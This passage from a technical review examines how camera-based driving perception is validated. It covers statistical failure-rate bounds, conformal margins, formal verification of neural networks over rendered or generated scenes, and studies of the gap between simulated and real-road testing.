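For example, suppose 50% of a program's scenes are rainy, compared with 10% on the road, and the two distributions are otherwise the same. Dry scenes are then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely on the road as in the program, so *c* is 1.8 and a bound of 0.075% becomes 0.135%.

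Real differences are rarely this simple. If a program has ten independent parameters, and each has some value that is twice as common on the road as in the program, *c* can reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The bound on the road failure rate is then 77%, which is too high to be useful. The badly parked car is a more extreme case because the program only produces angles between 10 and 20 degrees. A real car at 8 degrees has zero density in the program, so no finite *c* exists. An engineer can exclude such scenes and add their share of real traffic to the bound, but must first know that share.

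Establishing *c* requires knowing how common every kind of scene is on the road, including the rarest. Matching the program to average traffic isn't enough, because *c* depends on the worst ratio, which is likely to occur where there is little data. The inequality also assumes that the detector behaves the same on a real scene as on a rendered one with the same parameters.

### What conformal methods add

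A sampling bound gives an upper limit on how often a system fails a fixed requirement. Conformal prediction instead calculates how large a margin the system needs. Suppose an engineer runs a detector on 999 random scenes, records its error in the distance to the car ahead, and sorts the errors. If a new scene comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th smallest recorded error. If that recorded error is 1.3 metres, a controller can subtract 1.3 metres from each estimate, and the true distance in a new scene will have a 99% chance of being at least as large as the reduced estimate.

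This works for any detector and any distribution of errors, but the guarantee is an average over all scenes. If 1% of the scenes are rainy nights, the margin could be too small on every one of them. The guarantee also doesn't automatically hold on real roads. *Perception with Guarantees* describes conformal guarantees as holding for the dataset considered, and versions that correct for a different distribution need the ratio *q*/*p*, which nobody knows.

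Neither method rules out rare failures. A detector that fails on one scene in 100,000 would probably pass 4,000 random runs, but it would fail about ten times a day in a fleet that encounters a million such scenes daily.

### Bounding a network's output

A proof has to cover infinitely many inputs with a finite calculation. Verifiers do this by pushing a whole set of inputs through the network at once. Take a tiny network with one input *x* between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of an image, and this output:

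$$y=\max(0,\,2x-1)+\max(0,\,1-2x)$$

Suppose *y* is a steering error that must stay below 1.5 degrees, and it is the sum of two terms. Each term is a ReLU, the most common building block in these networks, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The simplest method tracks a separate range for each term. Both can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the method can only show that the sum is at most 2, and the proof fails. The true maximum is 1 because the two terms are never large at the same time, but separate ranges don't capture that.

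Linear bound propagation keeps it by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. If the input *z* of a ReLU lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, then

$$\max(0,z)\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

In the example, *z* runs from −1 to 1 in both terms. The first term is at most *x* and the second is at most 1 − *x*, so their sum is at most 1 and the requirement holds for every brightness.

In larger networks, the lines leave gaps that grow from layer to layer. The computed range is still sound, meaning that it always contains the true range, but it may be too wide to prove anything. In that case, the verifier splits the input range and bounds each piece separately, a method called branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with such splitting.

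VGG-16, the largest image classifier described among the competition's benchmarks, has 138 million parameters. The properties cover changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values, but listing a property doesn't mean any tool has proved it. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verifiers implicitly assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run with rounding errors, so a result very close to the limit can change with the software that runs the network.

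These benchmarks mostly define their inputs as small changes to the pixels of one image. To prove something about scenes, a verifier needs a mathematical description of the images that a range of scenes can produce.

### A generative network in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to generate those images. They studied an aircraft taxiing system much like TaxiNet. The controller's network receives a greyscale image of only 8 by 16 pixels, but dividing each of the 128 pixel values into two ranges would still give 2¹²⁸ combinations, far too many to check.

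Their generator takes four numbers: the plane's distance from the centreline, its angle to the centreline, and two "latent" variables for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. They trained the generator on 10,000 images from X-Plane, then trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to reproduce its output. They connected this network to the controller's network to get a single function from the four numbers to a steering angle.

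The proof divides the plane's positions and angles into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For every cell, a verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller could choose, and the equations of motion then give the cells that the plane could reach next. The runway ends 10 metres from the centreline, so Katz and colleagues mark every cell beyond that distance as unsafe. They then mark every cell from which the plane could reach a marked one, and repeat until there are no new cells to mark. A plane that starts in an unmarked cell can never leave the runway.

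This covered every starting position on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. Katz and colleagues also proved that a plane starting anywhere on the runway, and heading up to 10 degrees away from the centreline, reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. They don't report the computing time.

Both guarantees hold only for images the generator can produce. To measure what this leaves out, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. The differences were mostly small, but not zero, and the proof doesn't bound their effect on the controller. The training images also came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore doesn't cover the afternoon shadows that had caused failures in TaxiNet.

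*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) presents a more recent method that drops the latent variables, so each state produces exactly one image. It covers four control problems, including a braking system in CARLA. Dropping the variables avoids spurious variation in the images, but a car at a given distance then always looks the same. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses stochastic image models instead.

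### The camera as geometry

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, object that learned image models are tested only on samples, so a proof that relies on one contains an unproved step. For an aircraft approaching a runway, they replaced the learned model with the equations of a pinhole camera.

In Santa Cruz and Shoukry's model, the world consists of the runway's two edges. The camera produces a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels, and a pixel is 1 if a runway edge crosses it. Whether two line segments cross depends only on the signs of four numbers, and ReLUs can compare signs because |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). The camera can therefore be written as a ReLU network with weights set by hand. This network uses 68 neurons per pixel for each edge, or about 35,000 in total. Perspective requires division, which ReLUs can't do exactly, so Santa Cruz and Shoukry describe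 the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway appear in the image.

The controller has two layers of 128 neurons. It had to avoid one unsafe state, an altitude of 200 metres with the nose tilted by one radian, and the model checker covered the next 20 time steps, or 2 seconds of flight. Each check of the flight model took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds. Checking the network took a further 76 seconds on average for each region of the state space. At that rate, checking all 4,096 regions would take about three and a half days on the same computer.

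This camera model avoids the mismatch between Katz and colleagues' generator and its training images, but it is exact only for a world with two lines and no noise. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the missing noise and the extra computation needed for more pixels among the model's limitations.

Newer geometric work starts from richer images. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) bounds how each pixel changes when the camera moves in three dimensions, using homographies, the formulas that relate two views of a flat surface. The method needs no simulator or learned image model. The paper's case study is a network that classifies runways, which suit the method because they are flat. A street with parked cars is much harder because moving the camera reveals previously hidden surfaces.

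### Contracts on perception error

Sayan Mitra and colleagues avoid describing images by using a perception contract, which specifies, for each true state of the vehicle, the set of estimates that the perception system may return. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a contract must contain every estimate that the real perception system returns over some range of environments, and the vehicle must stay safe with any estimates that the contract allows.

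Suppose a car is *x* metres from the centre of its lane, the camera estimates this as *x̂*, and at each step the controller moves the car back by half the estimate. If the contract limits the error to *e* metres, the next offset satisfies

$$|x_{\text{next}}|=\left|x-\tfrac12\hat x\right|\le\tfrac12|x|+\tfrac12 e$$

If the car starts within 0.6 metres of the centre and *e* is at most 0.6, the right-hand side never exceeds 0.6, so the car always stays within that distance. The proof takes one line and doesn't involve the detector, so it would be the same for a detector with a billion parameters.

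*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied this to flight systems with 6 and 12 state variables: an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. The algorithm builds the contract from data and narrows the range of states and conditions until it can prove the requirement. It can also identify conditions that may be unsafe, such as a low sun.

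The unproved step is that the real perception system obeys the contract. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, people check this empirically because the perception system is too complex. But even if 4,000 random images all satisfy the contract, up to 0.075% of images could still violate it. For a camera that takes ten images a second, that would allow 27 violations an hour, while the safety proof assumes there are none. A single bad estimate may do no harm, but proving that would require a weaker contract.

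### Bounds on the images of a reconstructed scene

All of these methods use a very simple image model or none. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses detailed scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs that software fits to photographs of a real or simulated place. The renderer draws an image by projecting every blob onto the camera's image plane, sorting them by depth, and blending their colours.

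Abstract rendering does this for a whole range of camera positions and computes a lower and an upper limit for the colour of each pixel. It uses linear bounds for most steps, but sorting the blobs by depth is harder. If two blobs could each be in front, a direct method may count both as the front one and overestimate the pixel's brightness. Li and colleagues therefore compare the blobs in pairs, which gives the same image for a fixed camera but tighter limits for a range of positions. In an example with three blobs, this lowered the upper limit for red from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value in random samples was 0.574.

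The largest scene, an airport, has 878,217 blobs. Computing upper and lower limits for each pixel in one 160 by 160 image, over a small range of camera positions, took 20 minutes. But the limits were loose. The average gap between a pixel's two limits was 0.64, compared with 0.07 in random samples, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in a second paper titled *Abstract Rendering*, passed such images on to a neural network verifier. They also added neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which store a scene in a neural network instead of blobs. They tested a ResNet classifier by moving the camera in a full circle around an object, divided into as many as 62,832 intervals, and a detector based on YOLOv2 by moving the camera in a straight line. This table gives some of their results:

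| Network and object | Scene model | Intervals correct in samples | Intervals proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, aeroplane | splats | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 hours |
| Classifier, truck | splats | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 hours |
| Detector, aeroplane | splats | 81.5% | 51.4% | 7 hours |
| Detector, truck | splats | 47.2% | 42.4% | 6 hours |
| Detector, truck | NeRF | 100.0% | 71.0% | 1 hour |

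For the truck classifier, sampling found errors in 28% of the intervals and the verifier proved that 32% had none, which leaves 40% undecided. These are undecided partly because the method bounds each pixel separately, so the verifier must also cover images in which neighbouring pixels take values that no single camera position would produce together.

The property checked for the detector is also weak. It requires a box with a confidence above a threshold, which was only 0.12 for the NeRF scenes, but the box doesn't have to overlap the true one. The analysis also assumes that the reconstructed scene matches reality, as Ji and colleagues state.

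### A steering network between clear weather and fog

A September 2026 paper by Ghalan and colleagues brings such proofs closest to ordinary driving. They trained four small networks to steer a car in CARLA using only a camera, on a highway and on an urban arterial road. For each road, they trained one network only in clear weather and another in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons.

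At each of many positions along the road, the simulator rendered one clear image and one with, say, fog. The proof covers every blend of the two:

$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{fog}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

The verifier therefore handles one unknown number per position instead of thousands of pixels. It splits the range of *s* into 16 pieces and computes how much the fog could change the steering in each piece.

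To turn this into a safety limit, Ghalan and colleagues calculated that the car has 67 centimetres to spare on each side. If a steering error Δδ lasts for *T* seconds at speed *v*, a car with wheelbase *L* drifts sideways by

$$y=\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

At 20 mph, with *T* = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 67 centimetres. A network passes if its average steering change along the road stays below that limit, even when *s* takes the worst value at every position. The arterial road has 133 positions, and each proof took a few minutes on one GPU.

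The team compared the proofs with laps in the simulator. The two agreed in 10 of 12 cases, excluding clear weather, where there is nothing to prove. In the other two, the car drove safely but the proof failed, because the proof allowed the fog or darkness to change from one position to the next in a way that no lap included. The car never left its lane when its network had passed the proof.

One result undermines the criterion, though. On the arterial road, the network trained only in clear weather left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. With each effect at full strength, its average steering change was 69% of the limit in fog and 37% in low sun. It exceeded the limit only at intermediate strengths, and Ghalan and colleagues take this to explain the failures. But the laps used full strength, so the car left its lane in conditions where the average was within the limit. Staying below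 the limit therefore doesn't guarantee that the car stays in its lane, and the proof only bounds the average steering change at fixed positions. A half-and-half blend of a clear and a foggy image also may not look like thinner fog. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet run laps in the intermediate conditions.

The largest scene and the largest networks in this work come from separate experiments. Ji and colleagues report computing bounds on images of scenes with up to a million blobs, but their networks were verified on images of a single aeroplane, car or truck. The largest steering network to pass verification had 101,888 ReLU neurons, and it passed for one simulated road in low sun. None of these results covers a full-size detector on a street with traffic.

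### Toy scenes and explicit assumptions

One objection is that such proofs cover only very simple scenes, and that even a proof for a detailed scene would apply to the renderer instead of the real world. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) acknowledges that there is no established way to mathematically model the range of images a system might encounter in reality. A generative model is a substitute for such a mathematical model.

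Defenders of formal verification can reply that every form of assurance rests on assumptions, and that a proof requires people to write them down. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers simulation, since 4,000 simulated runs without a failure depend just as much on the renderer. It is a less convincing defence of the guarantee itself, because writing down an assumption only helps if someone can check it.

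Contracts are best suited to real-world checks, because engineers can drive a car with accurate positioning equipment, compare the camera's estimates with the true positions, and count the violations without a renderer. Katz and colleagues' distance measure is less useful for this because it compares generated images with images from a flight simulator.

For reconstructed scenes, *QuantileGS* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the colour errors in images rendered from Gaussian splats. In principle, a verifier could widen every pixel's range by such a bound, and the result would apply to real photographs with a stated probability. But wider ranges make proofs harder, and even with the present ranges, 40% of the views of a single truck remain undecided.

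## Do failures in generated scenes predict failures on the road?

A counterexample, a failure rate or a proof from generated scenes is useful to a carmaker only if the system behaves similarly on real roads. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, describes two ways that differences between simulation and the road can mislead testers. In a false alarm, the system fails in simulation but wouldn't fail on the road, so engineers waste time on a problem with the simulator. False confidence is more dangerous, because the system passes in simulation and then fails in traffic.

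The gap can be divided into three parts. The appearance gap is the difference between a rendered image and a photograph of the same scene. For the badly parked car, it includes the way the game engine draws paint, tyres and shadows. The content gap is the difference between the scenes a program produces and the scenes that occur. For instance, some badly parked cars have trailers, but the program never generates one. The behaviour gap is the difference in how things move and react. A simulated driver may pull out where a real one would wait, and the tested vehicle may brake or turn differently from its simulated copy.

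The density-ratio bound on road failure rates deals only with the content gap. Measuring the other two takes real images or a real vehicle.

### From the simulator to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests with a real car. They used a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5 at GoMentum Station, a California test site, and built a digital copy of part of the site from lidar scans and photographs. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross the road, hesitates partway and then walks on.

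A Scenic program fixes the starting positions of the car and the pedestrian and randomly chooses three numbers: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far she walks before hesitating (4 to 7 metres), and how long she hesitates (1 to 3 seconds). The car's centre must always stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre. Of 1,294 simulated runs, about 2% violated this requirement.

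For the track, the team chose two of these failures (F1 and F2), three marginal cases that had passed but had settings close to those of failures (M1 to M3), and two cases surrounded by other safe ones (S1 and S2). A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The distances in this table are the smallest in each run, in metres:

| Test case | Simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
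|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of cases that had failed in simulation were unsafe (62.5%), and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of cases that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe (93.3%). Assuming the runs are independent, the simulated and track results would agree this well by chance less than 1% of the time.

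So the simulator was good at picking out dangerous tests. This is useful because track testing takes a lot of time and people. Eight people spent half a day setting up the scenario and another half-day on about 25 runs. Track tests drawn at random from the same program would mostly have been safe.

The 62.5% is a poor estimate of how many simulated failures are real. It is based on eight runs, so the 95% interval is about 24% to 91%, and all eight come from two test cases. The team also skipped a group of simulated failures with long starting delays because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce them.

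#### Why some results didn't carry over

Some of the mismatch came from staging the test. The platform couldn't start automatically when the car reached a given point, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand. The dummy moves at 1 metre per second. If the trigger is half a second late, the dummy is 50 centimetres behind schedule, which is more than the 27 centimetres by which F1 failed in simulation. A failure that narrow can easily disappear on the track. M3 is harder to explain because it cleared the limit by 3.35 metres in simulation but came 56 centimetres too close in one track run. The team lists other possible causes, including GPS errors, differences in the sensor data, and Apollo running on different hardware.

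Fremont and colleagues tried to remove the error in the dummy's timing. For four track runs with accurate GPS logs, they worked out the dummy's actual timing, entered it into the simulator and ran each case five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which is roughly the worst deviation between two paths in space or time. Being one metre off at a single point gives a distance of 1, as does being one second late throughout. The real and simulated paths were 5 to 11 apart on average, while repeated simulations of the same case were only 1 to 4 apart.

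The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope correctly. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation among the simulations must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

An upper bound on the Skorokhod distance would let engineers transfer a guarantee from simulation to the track if the simulated margin were large enough. With a distance of 5, the simulated car would have to stay at least 7.5 metres from the pedestrian to guarantee 2.5 metres in reality. The simulated car came closer than that in all seven test cases. The team concluded that the simulator was accurate enough to find similar behaviour but not to support guarantees about the real car.

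#### What the track tests covered

The team replayed the logs of the six unsafe runs to find the causes. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The other four were planning failures, in which Apollo typically alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. F1 was unsafe once because of perception and once because of planning, so a reproduced failure may not have a single cause.

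Only one of the six failures therefore involved perception, and Apollo identified obstacles from lidar data, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether a camera-based detector makes the same mistakes on rendered images as on real ones. The dummy followed its programmed path whatever the car did, whereas a real pedestrian might have stepped back. The track tests therefore did not measure the part of the behaviour gap that comes from pedestrians reacting to the car.

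### Searching real data with a scenario program

Staging every simulated failure on a track would be slow, and it is often unnecessary for a detector, which can be tested on images alone. Suitable real images may already exist. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) uses the scenario program that produced the simulated failures to search for real images of the same kind of scene. Engineers can then run the detector on those images.

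A real image matches if the program could have produced its labels. Let *M* again be the set of scenes that the program can produce, and let *l* be the labels of the image. The condition is

$$\exists\,m\in M\;\;\exists\,C\text{ one-to-one}:\quad m(o,k)=l\big(C(o),k\big)\;\text{ for every object } o \text{ in } m \text{ and shared property } k$$

Here *C* pairs each object in the program's scene with a different object in the image. Paired objects must agree on every property that both the program and the labels include, such as position and heading. The image may contain other objects, so a query for two crossing cars still matches if a third car is nearby.

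The algorithm checks one property at a time, in an order that puts each property after those it depends on. For the badly parked car, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Is the car with the camera on a road?
2. Does it face the direction of traffic?
3. Is there a point on the curb from which the program could have placed the parked car at its labelled position?
4. Is the parked car's angle to the road between 10 and 20 degrees on either side?

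Each question goes to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution. If the answer is yes, the algorithm replaces that property with its labelled value, which keeps later questions small. If the answer is no, it tries another pairing of objects. The algorithm checks any `require` statements last.

A program that works well for generating scenes can be too exact for searching. The badly parked car is always half a metre from the curb before Scenic turns it, and the camera car always faces exactly along the road. A real scene would not match if the parked car were 53 centimetres from the curb or the camera car pointed one degree to the left. The program would need ranges instead of these exact values. Kim and colleagues recommend ranges when labels are noisy, and their queries typically let the camera car point up to 15 degrees from the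 direction of traffic.

#### Matches in nuScenes

Kim and colleagues searched 700 nuScenes images from Boston for five kinds of scene. They also asked three people to search the same images by hand, and counted an image only if all three had chosen it:

| Scene | Found by all three people | Found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing in an intersection | 5 | 7 |
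| Camera car driving against traffic, another vehicle close by | 0 | 2 |
| Four vehicles on a two-lane road, two each way | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the people had agreed on. The four extra images in the second and third rows were correct matches that the people had missed. Of the 16 extra images of pedestrians, eight were correct and eight came from wrong labels, such as one that placed a pedestrian in the intersection when she was on the pavement beside it.

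Each search took between 7 and 40 minutes, while the people needed about an hour for all five. The algorithm wasn't faster overall, but it didn't take up anyone's time. Its main limitation is that it slows down on crowded scenes. If a program has two other cars and the image contains ten, there are 90 ways to pair them, and with four cars in the program there are 5,040. The algorithm skips many pairings that can't match, but the search time still grows exponentially. The comparison with people used only images with at most four objects.

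The labels also limit what engineers can check. The nuScenes labels gave each object's position, heading and type but not its colour, and the algorithm ignores any property that isn't labelled. A query based on VerifAI's failure with the orange car would return cones in front of cars of any colour, so it wouldn't test whether the car's colour caused the failure.

Kim and colleagues didn't run a detector on the matching images they found, so their paper provides a way to check simulated failures but doesn't measure how many persist in real data. Small numbers of matches would also make such a measurement uncertain. If a detector passed all seven images of crossing vehicles, it could still fail on up to 35% of such scenes, at 95% confidence and assuming that the images are independent. If it passed both images in the fourth row, the limit would be 78%.

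#### Staging one event in three ways

If no recording matches, as with the car cutting in, someone has to stage the event. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, start with a synthetic video of a dangerous event, rebuild it in CARLA and then stage it on a closed proving ground. They keep the same road layout, participant roles, relative motion and order of passing, but allow the appearance and exact timing to change. They argue that a comparison without this matching can't separate differences in appearance from differences in content, because two videos labelled "cut-in" can differ in speed, direction and the space between the cars.

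They tested three vision-language-action models, which take images and return a description of the scene and a path for the vehicle. The events were a cut-in and a pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road. The average combined score was 0.259 on the synthetic videos, 0.291 in CARLA and 0.325 on the proving ground. The models did best on real footage overall, but for the cut-in they did best in CARLA.

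Two events are too few to establish whether real or generated images are harder in general, but the results are a reason not to assume that real images are always harder. The choice of model affected scores more than the source of the images did, with averages ranging from 0.131 to 0.405 across models.

### How similar do the images have to be?

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, argue that photorealism, which simulator developers often aim for, is the wrong standard for safety testing. They define fidelity for a single generated image by comparing it with real images of the same scene, and distinguish four kinds of fidelity.

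Input fidelity means that the pixels are similar. Output fidelity means that the network returns similar results for both images. If *x*ₛ is the generated image, *x*ᵣ a real one and *f* the network, the two conditions are

$$D_{\text{in}}(x_s,x_r)\le\varepsilon_{\text{in}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{\text{out}}\big(f(x_s),f(x_r)\big)\le\varepsilon_{\text{out}}$$

where each *D* is a measure of distance and each ε is a tolerance. Latent-feature fidelity applies the same kind of test to the network's internal layers. Safety-aware fidelity requires only that the network makes the same safety-relevant judgements about both images.

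Similar pixels guarantee similar outputs only if the network is locally robust around the generated image and the real image falls within the range of that robustness. Verifiers try to prove this robustness for small pixel changes. A game engine's picture of a street usually differs from a photograph by far more than such changes, however realistic it looks to a person.

Safety-aware fidelity is less strict about harmless differences. If a simulator badly draws a pedestrian 200 metres away, and the vehicle is moving slowly, it doesn't matter whether the detector finds her. But it still requires the simulator to reproduce dangerous mistakes, so if the detector misses a nearby pedestrian in the photograph, it should miss her in the generated image too.

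#### Three detectors on 90 images

Cheng and colleagues tested this idea on 90 real images from KITTI. They made synthetic versions by restyling the photographs to look like CARLA, and by having an image generator redraw them from their edges or from a depth map. They then ran three detectors and counted the inconsistent predictions, meaning objects that a detector found in one version of the image but not in the other. They ignored small objects, on the assumption that these are too far away to matter. The table shows the lowest total for each combination, after they had adjusted the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images:

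| Detector | CARLA style | Redrawn from edges | Redrawn from depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 | 216 | 230 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 | 475 | 592 |
| SSD300 | 105 | 107 | 240 |

Even the best combinations had more than one inconsistent prediction per image. Redrawing from edges was about as good as the CARLA style for SSD300 but twice as bad for FCOS, so no single fidelity rating for a simulator holds for every detector.

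In one example, a detector missed two cars in the photograph that it found in the synthetic version, a case of false confidence. It also missed one car in the synthetic version that it found in the photograph, which is a false alarm. The totals combine both kinds of disagreement, although a safety engineer would care much more about false confidence.

Adjusting the images helped only modestly. For SSD300 and the CARLA style, the worst setting gave 130 inconsistent predictions and the best gave 105. Cheng and colleagues tried 125 settings for each combination and scored them on the same 90 images, so part of this difference could be luck. They leave a test on separate images to future work.

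### Matching outputs, different evidence

A network that predicts steering angles may return the same angle for a photograph and its generated copy for different reasons. For example, it may use the edge of the road in the photograph and an oddly drawn patch of sky in the copy. In that case, the matching angles are no reason to expect a match in the next scene, where the sky is different.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, propose a measure of this problem called decisive feature fidelity. For each image, a search looks for a small change that would alter the network's output. The places where the image has to change form a map of the evidence on which the output depends. The method averages this map over a 16 by 16 grid and compares the real and synthetic versions:

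$$\text{DFF}=\frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\big(M_r(p)-M_s(p)\big)^2$$

*M*ᵣ(*p*) and *M*ₛ(*p*) are the values of the two maps in grid cell *p*. Despite the name, a lower number means higher fidelity.

Safaei and colleagues tested three networks with fixed weights on 2,126 pairs of images from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated copy of five KITTI sequences with the same camera path. One network predicts a steering angle. The other two are parts of a driving network called YOLOP, and they mark the drivable area and the lane lines. None of them detects cars, so the results may not apply to a detector.

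In a pilot with a single pair of images, the team tuned an image generator to make the drivable-area outputs match more closely. The error between the two outputs fell by 74%, but the distance between the evidence maps rose by 16%. Including the evidence distance in the tuning limited that rise to 7%. For lane lines, however, tuning on the outputs alone also reduced the evidence distance. On held-out pairs, tuning with the evidence distance reduced that distance for all three networks.

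#### Naming the evidence

Developers can't tell what to fix in a simulator from a difference between two heat maps. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, October 2026) adds a second network that labels each part of the image as one of 19 types, such as road, building or sky. For each type, the method averages the evidence over the grid cells where that type appears, then compares the averages between the real and synthetic images.

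They used the same 2,126 pairs and three tasks. In the synthetic images, the steering network relied more on terrain, walls and sky, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. The drivable-area network relied more on cars, poles and walls. Walls and sky gained the most weight for lane lines, while terrain, fences and traffic signs lost weight. A developer could start by checking how the simulator draws those things.

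The steering results need particular caution. Each search is meant to move the network's output to a chosen target, and Safaei and colleagues use a remaining distance of 0.08 as the benchmark for convergence. The median distance in a sample of 50 steering runs was 0.40. If a search didn't reach its target, its map may not show what would change the steering angle. The searches for the two YOLOP outputs came much closer, with medians below 0.01.

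#### The November 2026 benchmark

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tested these measures more thoroughly. They had ten image generators redraw each of 96 selected KITTI scenes in the style of Virtual KITTI, which gave 2,880 comparisons across the same three tasks. In 426 of them (14.8%), the synthetic image ranked high on visual similarity and matching outputs, but the evidence had shifted more than usual.

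If the two rankings were unrelated, about 13.5% of comparisons would fall into this group, so the 426 cases are only slightly more than chance would produce. The share still matters because it would be close to zero if good visual and output scores guaranteed similar evidence. The rank correlation between output agreement and evidence distance was also weak, at +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. For steering, better agreement went with a slightly larger shift in the evidence.

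"High" is relative here, because the outputs generally agreed poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines. One example the paper gives of a faithful-looking lane-line output scored 0.20. Many of the 426 cases may therefore be images where both the output and the evidence differ considerably, rather than right answers for the wrong reason.

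The strongest support for the measure comes from an experiment in which the team knew what each network relied on. They trained one copy of the steering network to read the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image, and another on images where the patch contained no useful information, so it had to use the road. On 60 new images, they set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network. The copies couldn't be distinguished by their outputs, but the evidence distance from the original was 2.1 times as large for the copy that read the patch as for the one that used the road.

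However, the measure depends heavily on how the evidence map is made. When Safaei and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different explanation method, the two methods' image rankings agreed closely for the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). An engineer who used the other method would therefore flag largely different steering images. The team also retrained generators to reduce the evidence distance and found no significant improvement, in contrast to the 2025 result. They changed both the type of tuning and the test protocol between the two papers, so they can't tell which change caused the difference.

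Evidence maps are useful for choosing images for a person to inspect, which is the use the team proposes. None of the three papers tests whether a simulator with a smaller evidence distance better predicts failures on the road. Safety-aware fidelity comes closer to addressing that question because it compares the mistakes directly, but Cheng and colleagues tested it on only 90 scenes.

### Few studies compare safety outcomes

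Lambertenghi and colleagues found the same weakness in a survey of 235 peer-reviewed studies, published since 2018, that measure or try to reduce the simulation-to-road gap. Of these, 179 try to reduce the gap and the other 56 only measure it. Fifteen of the studies that only try to reduce the gap include no substantive test of whether their method works.

| What the study measured | Number of studies |
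|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception results | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or paths | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies appear in more than one row. This small overlap matters because a more realistic image doesn't necessarily make a test more accurate. A study would have to measure the images, the vehicle's behaviour and the test's outcome together to establish a link between realism and accuracy.

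Comparisons with the real world are also less common than the word "validation" suggests. In 55 studies, the reference was real in every respect the survey records, including the road, traffic, sensors and vehicle controls. Fifty of these studies used physical vehicles or hardware, and the other five used recordings. A recording is enough to check a detector on fixed images but can't replace a closed-loop test.

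The survey lists 56 studies of camera perception but only 12 of the realism of pedestrians and similar road users. Companies that operate automated vehicles may have much better comparisons of simulated and real failures, but the survey does not cover unpublished results.

### What approval bodies ask for

According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, two recently adopted United Nations rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, require safety evidence from a combination of virtual, track and real-world tests. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible and fit for purpose.

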